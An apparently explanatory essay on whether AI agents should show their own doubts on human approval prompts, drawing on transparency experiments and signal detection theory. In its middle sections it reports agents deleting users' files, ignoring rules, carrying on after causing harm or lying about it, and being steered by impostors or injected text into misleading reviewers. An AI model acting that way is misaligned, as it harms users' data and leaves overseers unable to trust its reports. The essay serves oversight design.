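# Should an AI Agent's Own Suspicions Be Shown to the People Who Approve Its Actions?

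## Approval prompts and how reviewers' decisions are measured

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by using tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Many agents stop before a consequential action and show an approval prompt, a screen where a person, called the reviewer, can allow or refuse the action.

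An agent may notice something relevant to the reviewer's decision before the approval prompt appears. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a folder named "old-backups". While listing the folder, the agent noted in its working text that one of the files had changed that morning. This is a suspicion, meaning an agent's belief that something about its task, surroundings, instructions or own conduct may be wrong. Most approval prompts have no place for a suspicion, so the reviewer sees only the delete command and a yes-or-no question.

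If the screen shows the agent's suspicion, a reviewer who reads about the changed file may refuse the deletion and save a live backup. But reviewers who often see doubts may start refusing sound and unsound actions alike, or may stop reading. To tell these outcomes apart, we need a few terms from research on automation and one idea from statistics.

### Where an agent pauses and what the reviewer sees

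An agent works in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the loop in its developer documentation. The language model receives the user's request and responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which decides on the next step. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. A larger job can take dozens of tool requests.

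When an action needs approval, the software pauses after the model requests it and waits until the person answers. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the software pauses before a test command but not before commands that only read, such as listing a directory. Users can add rules that allow, forbid or always ask about particular commands, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces these rules, "not the model".

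Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems and found approval prompts in 15 of them. Some systems prompt before every action. Some let the agent act freely inside a sealed-off environment and prompt only when an action would reach outside it, and others prompt when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns. In nearly all of these designs, the kind of action triggers the prompt, regardless of what the agent may have noticed. Microsoft's Agent Framework is an exception because developers can configure an agent to consult a person when its confidence drops below a threshold.

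Agents take some actions without asking a person for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them used approval prompts at least sometimes. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, operated a remote browser and gave the user no chance to approve or deny anything it did there, including opening Gmail. The Claude chatbot, on a setting labelled "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking.

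Anthropic's documentation reproduces an approval prompt for a test command. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a line noting that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The reviewer can answer yes, answer yes and skip the question for similar commands in future, hand further approvals to an automatic classifier, or answer no. The reviewer can also attach a comment to a yes or a no, and the software passes the comment to the agent.

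The command in that prompt is what will run, and the description is the agent's own explanation of it. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* lists the command, the description and a time limit as the parameters that the model passes to the tool. A reviewer who cannot read shell commands therefore has to rely on the agent's account of its own action. An agent can mention a doubt in the description, but the format includes no instruction to do so. Anthropic also gives its agents a separate way to ask the user multiple-choice questions, for choices such as which database to use, but the agent has to decide to ask.

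This prompt is fairly informative by industry standards. Wang and colleagues found that the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line, and some contain little more than a request to allow "this action". Several products give more detail when an agent edits a file, showing the old and new text side by side, and a few systems present a whole plan for approval. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal agent, attaches a "contextual rationale" to each request along with the tool's name and arguments.

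Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, point out that a developer facing such a request has to judge both the operation's consequences and whether it fits the agent's task. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list what an agent should convey to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused and whether it reached the goal. They add that it should help the user check its behaviour. The typical prompt covers only what the agent is about to do. In the backup example, the reviewer learns that a folder will be deleted but would have to look inside it to learn anything more.

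### Three levels of transparency

Engineers faced this problem with robots and drones well before language models. In their field, transparency means showing an operator what an automated system intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen as a result. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the standard model, which has three levels of information.

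Level 1 shows the operator the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the likely consequences the agent predicts, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain these forecasts are. For the backup folder, level 1 would be "free up disk space by deleting old-backups". Level 2 might be that the folder is the largest on the disk and that its name marks it as out of date. Level 3 might be that the deletion will free 40 gigabytes and cannot be undone.

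Chen and colleagues adapted the levels from a theory of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Each level in that theory builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat the levels as separate kinds of information, so a display can leave one out. For example, an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

Most approval prompts show only part of level 1, the action without the goal. A suspicion has no fixed place in the scheme. "This file changed this morning" belongs with the reasons at level 2, though it is a reason against the action, and "I am not sure that these backups are out of date" is closer to the uncertainty at level 3. The difference between reasons for and against an action matters when reading the many experiments on transparency, because a display can explain fully why the agent chose an action without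 giving any grounds for doubting it.

### Trust, reliance and workload

Those experiments measure several things, including trust and reliance, which are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of going along with the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the ways of measuring both and stresses that they can diverge. A reviewer with little faith in an agent may still approve everything because a deadline is near. A rise in a trust score therefore does not show that reviewers are making better decisions.

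Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Appropriate reliance is the matching behaviour: accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice or a wrong action, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. At an approval prompt, a reviewer over-relies on the agent by letting it delete a backup that is still in use, and under-relies by stopping it from deleting files that really are junk. Older automation literature calls these errors misuse and disuse.

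Chen and colleagues state that more transparency need not mean more trust. If a system is unreliable, a good display should lower the operator's trust in it. A doubt shown on an approval prompt is likewise meant to lower the reviewer's trust in one action without changing their trust in the rest.

Researchers also measure workload, the mental effort that a task such as reading demands. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After the task, participants rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs to show which mattered most, and their answers set the weights for an overall score. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average. Either way, the score measures how hard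 the task felt, which may not match how well participants did it. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as a display grows, because the operator has more to take in, although a display that works some things out for the operator can offset part of the rise.

### Telling good proposals from bad ones

If reviewers who see an agent's doubts refuse more bad actions than reviewers who don't, they may also be refusing more good ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes between reviewers' ability to tell good actions from bad and their general tendency to refuse.

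The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of good proposals that the reviewer approves, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer approves. Chen and colleagues define both rates the same way. A "false alarm" here is the dangerous error of approving a bad action, although in everyday speech the term suggests a needless refusal.

The theory assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer some overall impression of soundness. Good proposals give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so the good and the bad form two overlapping bell curves, which the standard version takes to be equally wide. The reviewer approves whatever falls above a personal cutoff. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

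d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, which is a problem in practice because people approve nearly all the prompts they see. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, which replaces a rate of 100% over n trials with (n − 0.5)/n. A reviewer who approved all of 20 bad proposals would then count as having approved 97.5% of them.

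Sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the detector cannot distinguish signal from noise (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). Response bias, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. The reviewer leans towards approving if c is negative and towards refusing if it is positive.

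A reviewer who approves 90% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones has a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.64, a clear leaning towards yes, since z(90%) is 1.28 and z(50%) is 0. Suppose the same reviewer approves 75% of good proposals and 27% of bad ones once the agent's doubts appear on the screen. The z values are now 0.67 and −0.61. Subtracting them gives a d′ of about 1.28 again, but c has moved to −0.03. Approvals of bad actions have fallen by almost half because the reviewer's cutoff has moved, not because the reviewer discriminates any better.

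A reviewer who actually used the doubts might still approve 90% of good proposals but only 27% of bad ones. The table compares the three cases for 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Good proposals refused (of 980) | Bad proposals approved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without doubts on screen | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 98 | 10 |
| Doubts make the reviewer stricter | 75% | 27% | 1.28 | −0.03 | 245 | about 5 |
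| Doubts help the reviewer discriminate | 90% | 27% | 1.89 | −0.33 | 98 | about 5 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here because it depends on the mix of good and bad proposals. With the table's mix, becoming stricter lowers the reviewer's accuracy from 89% to 75%. In a test with equal numbers of good and bad proposals, the same change would raise accuracy from 70% to 74% and look like an improvement. Experimenters often include far more bad proposals than real work would supply, because with only 20 bad proposals, chance alone can move d′ by about 0.3. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people working with AI mostly report accuracy and agreement, neither of which shows whether a design has moved the threshold.

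The value of showing reviewers an agent's doubts depends on whether the doubts change c (how readily reviewers reject proposals) or d′ (how well they tell bad proposals from good ones). A manager can change c without the agent's help by telling reviewers to be stricter, and a designer can do so by putting the same warning on every prompt. The agent's knowledge adds something to the decision only if it raises d′. For that to happen, the doubts have to appear more often on bad proposals than on good ones, and reviewers have to act on the difference.

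A shift in c can still be useful. The best cutoff depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm each kind of error does. In the table, the stricter reviewer refuses 147 more good actions and stops between four and five more bad ones, so the shift is worthwhile if approving a bad action does more than about 32 times as much harm as refusing a good one. That is easily true of deleting a company's only backup, but almost never true of running a test suite.

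## Kinds of suspicion and the argument for showing them

Whether an agent's doubts help a reviewer tell good proposals from bad ones depends partly on what the doubts are about. Suppose an agent manages a company's shared file server. It receives a request from a staff account to "clear unused storage", searches the server, and proposes deleting a 200-gigabyte folder called "exports". The administrator on duty receives an approval prompt.

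Agents have destroyed files in much this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 207 of them, an agent had done harm or someone had demonstrated an attack, and 39% of those 207 were deletions. Where the reports gave the outcome, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. People post about disasters more than about uneventful clean-ups, so these figures don't show how often agents delete the wrong thing.

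Before the prompt appears, the agent might have any of six suspicions about the deletion:

| Kind of suspicion | A note the agent could write | What the reviewer could check | Cost of a false report | Whom it may embarrass or accuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | "'Unused' could mean unopened for a year, or not needed by any program." | What the requester meant | A needless question | Whoever worded the request |
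| Low confidence | "I am 80% sure that this folder is unused." | Only the agent's record over many cases | A sound deletion refused | Nobody but the agent |
| Discovery | "Something wrote to this folder an hour ago." | The folder's timestamps | A few minutes of looking | Usually nobody |
| Suspicion of a person | "This account never asks for deletions." | The account's history, and the account holder | An honest colleague under suspicion | The account holder |
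| Report on itself | "I skipped the check for a backup." | The log of the agent's actions, or the backup itself | One extra check | The agent and its developer |
| Suspected test | "These files look made up. This may be a test." | Whether anyone is running a test | A confused reviewer | Whoever set the task |

Only the person who gave the instruction can settle what "unused" means. A company may have to keep a folder of tax records that nobody has opened for two years. Wang and colleagues call some ambiguities irreducible because the missing information is in the user's head, where no model can get at it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case of this kind from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only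 the local copies.

An agent can often deal with ambiguity by asking a question before it proposes anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped itself, it did so 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation.

"I am 80% sure" is a confidence display, the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right, given without reasons. The reviewer has nothing to look up, but can use the number, if it is accurate, to compare the risks of approving and refusing. Approving carries a 20% chance of deleting a folder in use, and refusing carries an 80% chance of keeping a useless one. Refusing is better if the wrong deletion would do more than four times as much harm as the wasted space, which is very likely unless a backup exists. The reviewer also has to know what the 80% refers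 to, which could be the chance that the folder is unused or the chance that the requester would want it gone.

A discovery is a suspicion based on a specific fact that the agent found and someone else can check. The suspicion can be wrong even if the fact is true, because a virus scanner or the agent's own search might have written to the folder. Still, a discovery gives the reviewer information that most prompts lack. Zhong and colleagues traced 31 of their reports partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a prompt to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

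A suspicion of a person is harder to check. The account's history is weak evidence, since people change jobs and cover for colleagues, so the administrator has to reach the account holder through another channel. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes two cases from an earlier study in which researchers attacked working agents. In one, a stranger changed a display name to match the owner's, and the agent deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email, then asked the owner to confirm through an account that the attacker might also have controlled. Agents that never suspect anyone are easy to exploit, but a false suspicion of a person does more damage to a bystander than any other note in the table.

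An agent's report on itself is easy to act on, because the administrator can run the backup check that the agent skipped. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection admitted that it would concentrate on the problem and "skip the step of checking the rules". An agent may also have reason to distrust its own thinking. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model that becomes convinced it should help someone gain outsized power should take this as a strong sign that it has been compromised or manipulated. If the model reported this suspicion, a reviewer would have no record to check it against.

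An agent may suspect that it is being tested, and safety testers often see models say so. A reviewer who knows whether a test is under way can easily settle the question. On a real server the suspicion is false, and it is dangerous because an agent that thinks the files are fake may delete them more freely. The administrator would want to know that the agent suspects a test, even though the note gives no reason to think that anyone needs "exports".

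### What counts as a suspicion

All six notes give the reviewer a reason to hesitate, whereas an explanation such as "I chose this folder because it is the largest and nobody has opened it since March" gives reasons to go ahead. An administrator who remembers that the auditors come every April may see a reason for doubt in that explanation, but that doubt would be the administrator's own.

A risk score from a separate checker is different again, because it measures how bad an error would be. In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic had a model rate nearly a million tool requests from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Deleting the "exports" folder would score about the same whether or not anyone still used it, unless the checker's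 input also showed the recent write.

Some doubts are harder to classify. Suppose the agent looks into the recent write and finds in the system log that a nightly indexing program made it. The agent no longer suspects anything, and the log entry becomes part of its explanation. If the agent merely assumes that an indexing program was responsible, it also has no suspicion under the definition, but it has learned nothing, and the reviewer still needs to know about the write. A sensible rule is to count a doubt as resolved only if the agent settled it with evidence that someone else could check. Another agent in Anthropic's incident log would have failed this test. When a user told it to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the closest-matching name and tried to delete it.

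A line such as "I can make mistakes" on every prompt is not a suspicion, because it concerns no particular action.

An agent can also pass on a doubt that began elsewhere. Claude Code has a scanner for prompt injection, which is instructions hidden in material an agent reads to divert it from its user's purpose. When the scanner finds something, it adds a warning to the text the agent works from. If the agent believes the warning and repeats it to the reviewer, the note counts as a suspicion. But the evidence came from the scanner, so the reviewer would do better to see the scanner's warning directly.

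Other doubts appear only when software makes the agent look for them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, added three reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviews had it look for choices the instructions left open, changes to the planned approach, and conclusions the evidence did not support. On five research tasks adapted from real problems, Codex disclosed the main issue only when the reviews were in place. In one task, a test of a connection to an outside service had passed by reusing a stored reply instead of contacting the service. These are still the agent's suspicions, since the agent forms and reports them. Five chosen cases cannot show how often the reviews would help, but they suggest that an agent may report no doubts only because nothing prompted it to look.

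### The argument in six premises

The case for putting suspicions on the approval prompt needs all of these to be true:

1. Reviewers decide better when they see the agent's suspicions.
2. Reviewers have the attention to read and use them.
3. Neither a note nor the absence of one reassures reviewers falsely.
4. Agents notice problems and report them truthfully.
5. Nobody can use the notes to mislead reviewers.
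6. The person approving the action is the best recipient.

"Decide better" here means a higher d′, or a stricter cutoff where the stakes justify it. The second premise can be false even if every note is useful. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a user's social media and reports every small change. The user overlooks one notice among dozens and doesn't realize that the agent has rescheduled a post to coincide with a sensitive event.

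The third premise matters because reviewers who get used to notes may take a prompt without one as a sign that all is well. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and a reviewer without notes approves 10 of the bad ones. Now the agent attaches notes to 12 of the bad proposals and 49 of the 980 good ones. The reviewer heeds most of the notes and approves only 3 of the 12. If the reviewer treats the other 8 bad proposals as before, 4 get through, and the total falls from 10 to 7. If the reviewer is reassured by the missing notes and approves all 8, the total rises to 11, and the notes have done harm even though the agent was honest.

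The fourth premise requires an agent both to notice the recent write and to mention it. Zhong and colleagues give some reason to doubt that agents will do so. In 68% of the reports that recorded an agent's reaction to harm it had done, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it lied about what had happened. These reactions came after the damage, when an agent has the most to hide, so they may not predict what it would write on an approval prompt before acting.

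Notes can mislead reviewers into approving a harmful action or rejecting a legitimate one. An attacker who controls the agent could have it write that the only risk is a full disk, which would hurry the administrator into approving. A false accusation against the account holder could lead a reviewer to reject a legitimate request.

In many products the person who gives the instruction also approves the action, which is a problem for the sixth premise. If a thief has taken over the staff account and the prompt goes back to that account, the thief will see the agent's suspicion. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent that asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the outsider who had requested the reset confirmed it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises that every flag should state the evidence, what is at stake and who owns the decision.

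The premises matter more for some kinds of suspicion than others. Once a discovery appears on the screen, it depends little on the agent's honesty because the administrator can look at the timestamp, whereas a bare "80% sure" depends entirely on the agent's honesty. If only the sixth premise fails, the suspicion may still be worth sending to someone else, such as a security team.

### Who would show the agent's account and who would leave it out

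Bansal and colleagues want agents to disclose more because they think users and agents need common ground, a shared understanding of the goal and of how the agent plans to reach it. Without it, users cannot correct a misunderstanding before the agent does something irreversible. In one of their invented examples, which closely resembles the storage case, an agent clearing a server deletes project documents that the user had meant to review first. They want agents to say more about steps that might surprise the user and less about steps the user expects.

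OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommends giving approvers enough context to understand what they are approving. It also recommends making agents aware of their own uncertainty about what users want, and showing users the agent's reasoning. Users could then notice when an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or when a third party is trying to manipulate it. But the paper warns that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write out, so displaying it may create a false sense of security. An agent asked afterwards to justify what it did is likely to invent reasons.

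In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called a classifier replaces the person for most approvals. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but withholds the agent's prose and the material the agent has read. Anthropic's reasons are that an agent's prose could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, and that the material an agent reads can contain prompt injections. Anthropic accepts a drawback, which is that if an agent names a particular job to cancel, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that several subscription plans would use the classifier by default.

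In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It was worse at catching overstepping when it could also see the agent's messages and the material the agent had read. This is evidence for leaving out the agent's account, but it concerns a model's decisions rather than a person's. Anthropic added the messages and the material together, so the result does not show which of them made the classifier worse. The messages would also have included both the agent's reasons for going ahead and any doubts, and these may affect a reader in opposite ways.

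Kodathala and colleagues make a similar argument about human approval. They argue that if the agent writes the text on the approval screen, the reviewer approves a description of the action rather than the action itself, and an agent under an attacker's control can write any description. They propose that software outside the agent's control generate the screen from the recorded command, with the agent's explanation either marked as untrusted or left out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) likewise builds the screen from a monitor's evidence.

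Auto mode would probably stop the deletion of "exports" even without information about the recent write, because the request is vague and the action is irreversible. But if the message had said "delete the exports folder", the classifier would receive a clear instruction and a matching command, with no sign that anything was still using the folder.

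## What happens when operators see a machine's reasons

The first premise in the case for showing suspicions is that reviewers decide better when they see them. The largest body of relevant evidence comes from transparency experiments, in which people accept or reject a machine's advice while seeing more or less of its reasoning. Most of that reasoning supports the advice, so these experiments are a better test of explanations than of suspicions. But they show how people use extra information in yes-or-no decisions, and many measure the acceptance of good and bad advice separately.

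### Choosing between two vehicles

Many of the experiments use a task from the University of Western Australia. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. A participant chooses one of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone or a robot boat, to search an area on a map. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score matters on that mission. Symbols on the map stand for conditions, such as rain, that change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path. A program called the Recommender uses all of this to propose one vehicle as Plan A. The participant has up to 30 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B.

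The low-transparency display shows how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, and includes bar graphs of how it calculated the scores. The graphs show a symbol for each condition that went into the calculation and the amount the Recommender added or subtracted.

The Recommender gives wrong advice on 20% of missions because it has left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. If it left out rain on the drone's path, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the graph, and a participant who compares the two can catch the error. Some missions with correct advice also contain an error that is too small to change the answer, so participants can't simply reject Plan A whenever they spot a mistake.

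In the first of two experiments, 73 students used both displays. With high transparency, they accepted 92% of the correct advice, up from 88%, but rejected no more of the wrong advice, and if anything slightly less. Response bias (c) moved from −0.30 to −0.48, meaning they leaned more towards yes, and sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly. The second experiment had 88 students and a design closer to the group's earlier work. The students again accepted more of the correct advice and were no better at rejecting wrong advice, although they reached correct decisions faster.

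Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones. On average, high transparency led people to accept correct advice more often and respond faster. It also increased their sensitivity and trust, and reduced their workload. It did not lead them to reject wrong advice more often, and it made them more inclined to agree.

### More good advice accepted, no more bad advice rejected

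Sensitivity can improve while people accept as much bad advice as before, because d′ also rises when people approve more good proposals and the same share of bad ones. Take the earlier reviewer, who approves 90% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones. If an explanation raises the first figure to 94% and the second stays at 50%, d′ goes from 1.28 to 1.55. Among 1,000 proposals of which 20 are bad, the reviewer now refuses 39 fewer good ones, which saves work, but still approves 10 bad ones. So d′ alone can't show whether a display makes approvals safer, and we also need to look at the share of bad proposals that people approve.

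Part of this asymmetry could be statistical, because each participant in these experiments saw about 40 missions with correct advice and only 10 with wrong advice for each display. That made the estimate of how often people rejected wrong advice much noisier. The experiments could have missed a modest improvement, though a large one is unlikely given that there were six of them and they did find a measurable shift towards agreeing.

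The asymmetry also appeared when the reliability of the advice varied. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a Recommender that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Participants chose a vehicle and judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. When the recommended plan was right, those who could see how the Recommender had calculated its scores got both answers right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw only the final scores. They also took 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision instead of 18, and reported less workload. So the fuller display helped people understand the advice, but it made no overall difference to how often they rejected wrong advice.

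With the fuller display, participants rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. This evidence is weak because the overall interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant. But it is consistent with people checking a system less when it is usually right, however much of its reasoning they can see. Approval prompts are probably closer to the 90% condition, or well beyond it, since users would soon abandon an agent that proposed something harmful one time in ten.

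Showing people the reasons can also lead them to check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Those with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, because people saved time and effort without losing accuracy. It would be less welcome at an approval prompt if the approver read a paragraph about why "exports" looks unused instead of checking the folder's timestamps.

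A recommendation may discourage people from examining the information beside it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students, who did half their missions with a recommended vehicle and half without. One group saw no extra information, one saw the system's calculated scores, and one also saw how it had calculated them. Students were slightly better at telling whether the information was accurate without a recommendation (94% against 93%), which suggests they examined it a little more closely. But they chose the right vehicle more often with a recommendation (89% against 85%).

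The extra information improved participants' choices only when a recommendation came with it. This result is tentative, because the difference between the two conditions was not itself significant. Still, it does not support the idea that a designer could fix overreliance by showing the facts and withholding the advice. An approval prompt could hardly withhold the advice anyway, since the advice is the proposed action that the reviewer has to judge.

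### Why the reviews disagree

Outside the vehicle task, literature reviews have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding still more information made it worse in some studies. A systematic review of 17 articles in Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found a trend towards better performance and situation awareness, with no added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents at work.

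*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) combined results statistically and reached the most favourable conclusions. According to a later paper that Wickens co-wrote, *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), the meta-analysis found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed, and that it also made people depend more on automation.

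Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was far more sceptical. Rajabiyazdi put the number of studies in Sargent and colleagues' analysis at 81, and found 46 experiments that met stricter conditions, including random assignment, 30 of which measured task performance. On a web page about the work, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi reports that one analysis of ten studies gave no grounds to conclude that transparency improves performance on average. In the slides, Rajabiyazdi goes further and finds "little evidence" that transparency is a principle that generalizes.

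The two meta-analyses grouped the experiments differently. Rajabiyazdi sorted them by how many kinds of information the more transparent display added, so that adding one fact would not count as the same treatment as adding four. Sargent and colleagues covered a wide range of displays, including raw data, the system's confidence in its own judgement, and instructions about how its algorithm works. Pooling such varied displays gives a more precise average, but of quite different things. Grouping only similar displays avoids this problem but may leave too few studies to detect an effect, so ten inconclusive studies do not show that transparency is useless.

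The tasks also differed, with some participants doing only one job while others had to watch for threats or manage several robots at the same time. Rajabiyazdi's own experiment asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system. It compared a graph of the factors behind the machine's conclusion, a set of decision rules, and both together. It found no evidence that presenting the reasons improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. With 24 people, only a fairly large effect would have shown up.

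The choice of measure also matters, because accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad advice. Suppose that 80% of the advice is right, and that a new display raises acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% but lowers rejection of wrong advice from 75% to 70%. Accuracy rises from 85.4% to 87.6%, even though people now let more errors through. A display can therefore greatly improve average accuracy without helping people stop bad actions.

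Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. If it is present, the true benefits are smaller than the published ones. On balance, the reviews suggest that explanations often help people respond to a machine's proposals. But designers can't use the reviews to predict the effect of a new display, and the reviews contain little about suspicions.

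### Displays that included uncertainty

A few experiments come closer to testing suspicions because their displays showed what the system was unsure of. In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, participants directed a team of uninhabited vehicles with the help of a planning agent. The first display gave basic information about the agent's plans, the second added its reasoning, and the third added predicted outcomes and uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that performance was best with the third display, without slowing responses or increasing workload. With that display, participants were also best at following the agent when it was right and at rejecting its plans when it was wrong. This is an exception to the asymmetry in the Australian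 experiments.

Mercado and colleagues added predictions and uncertainty in one step, so either could have produced the improvement. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, separated them in a similar base-defence task. The first display showed reasoning, the second added predictions, and the third also added uncertainty. Performance was again best with the third. Workload did not rise, but participants took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. A delay of a few seconds would be acceptable before an irreversible action.

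Other results are less encouraging. One experiment used a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Showing participants the robot's predictions helped them understand what it was doing and what it would do next, but adding its uncertainty gave no further benefit. Bhaskara also found that uncertainty information had conflicting effects on usability ratings, raising them in Mercado and colleagues' experiment and lowering them in an early version of Stowers and colleagues' work. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a bare statement of confidence did not improve accuracy in the vehicle task.

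Small differences in wording can matter too. The 2018 paper describes another experiment, in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and when the information had come in, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". Adding the reason made participants less complacent and improved their route choices, but those who also saw the time did about as badly as those who saw no reason.

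The authors suggest that the time was ambiguous because it could mean either that the report was fresh enough to rely on or that the fog had probably lifted. The note about the server folder, "Something wrote to this folder an hour ago", has the same weakness. An administrator who knows that idle folders should show no recent writes will understand why this matters, but others may not. The note would be easier to understand if it said "Something wrote to this folder an hour ago, so a program may still be using it".

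Even the plain reason did not help everyone. In a follow-up where participants had information about both the original and the suggested route, reasons harmed people who had scored high on a complacency questionnaire more than they helped anyone else. Reasons seem most useful when they tell people something they could not already see.

### Stakes, time and the choice to look

In Loft and colleagues' experiment, participants could lose more money on high-risk missions, where they used the calculator more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. Their workload also rose, which the researchers consider acceptable given the better decisions. Raising the perceived stakes therefore improved participants' checking and decisions, which additional reasoning had not done. An approval prompt that states plainly that a deletion is permanent might have a similar effect, even without showing the agent's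 reasoning.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each vehicle mission. With 12 seconds, people used the automated advice less accurately and found the task harder. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall but did not offset the effects of time pressure. A software developer who wants to get back to work may spend much less than 12 seconds on an approval prompt.

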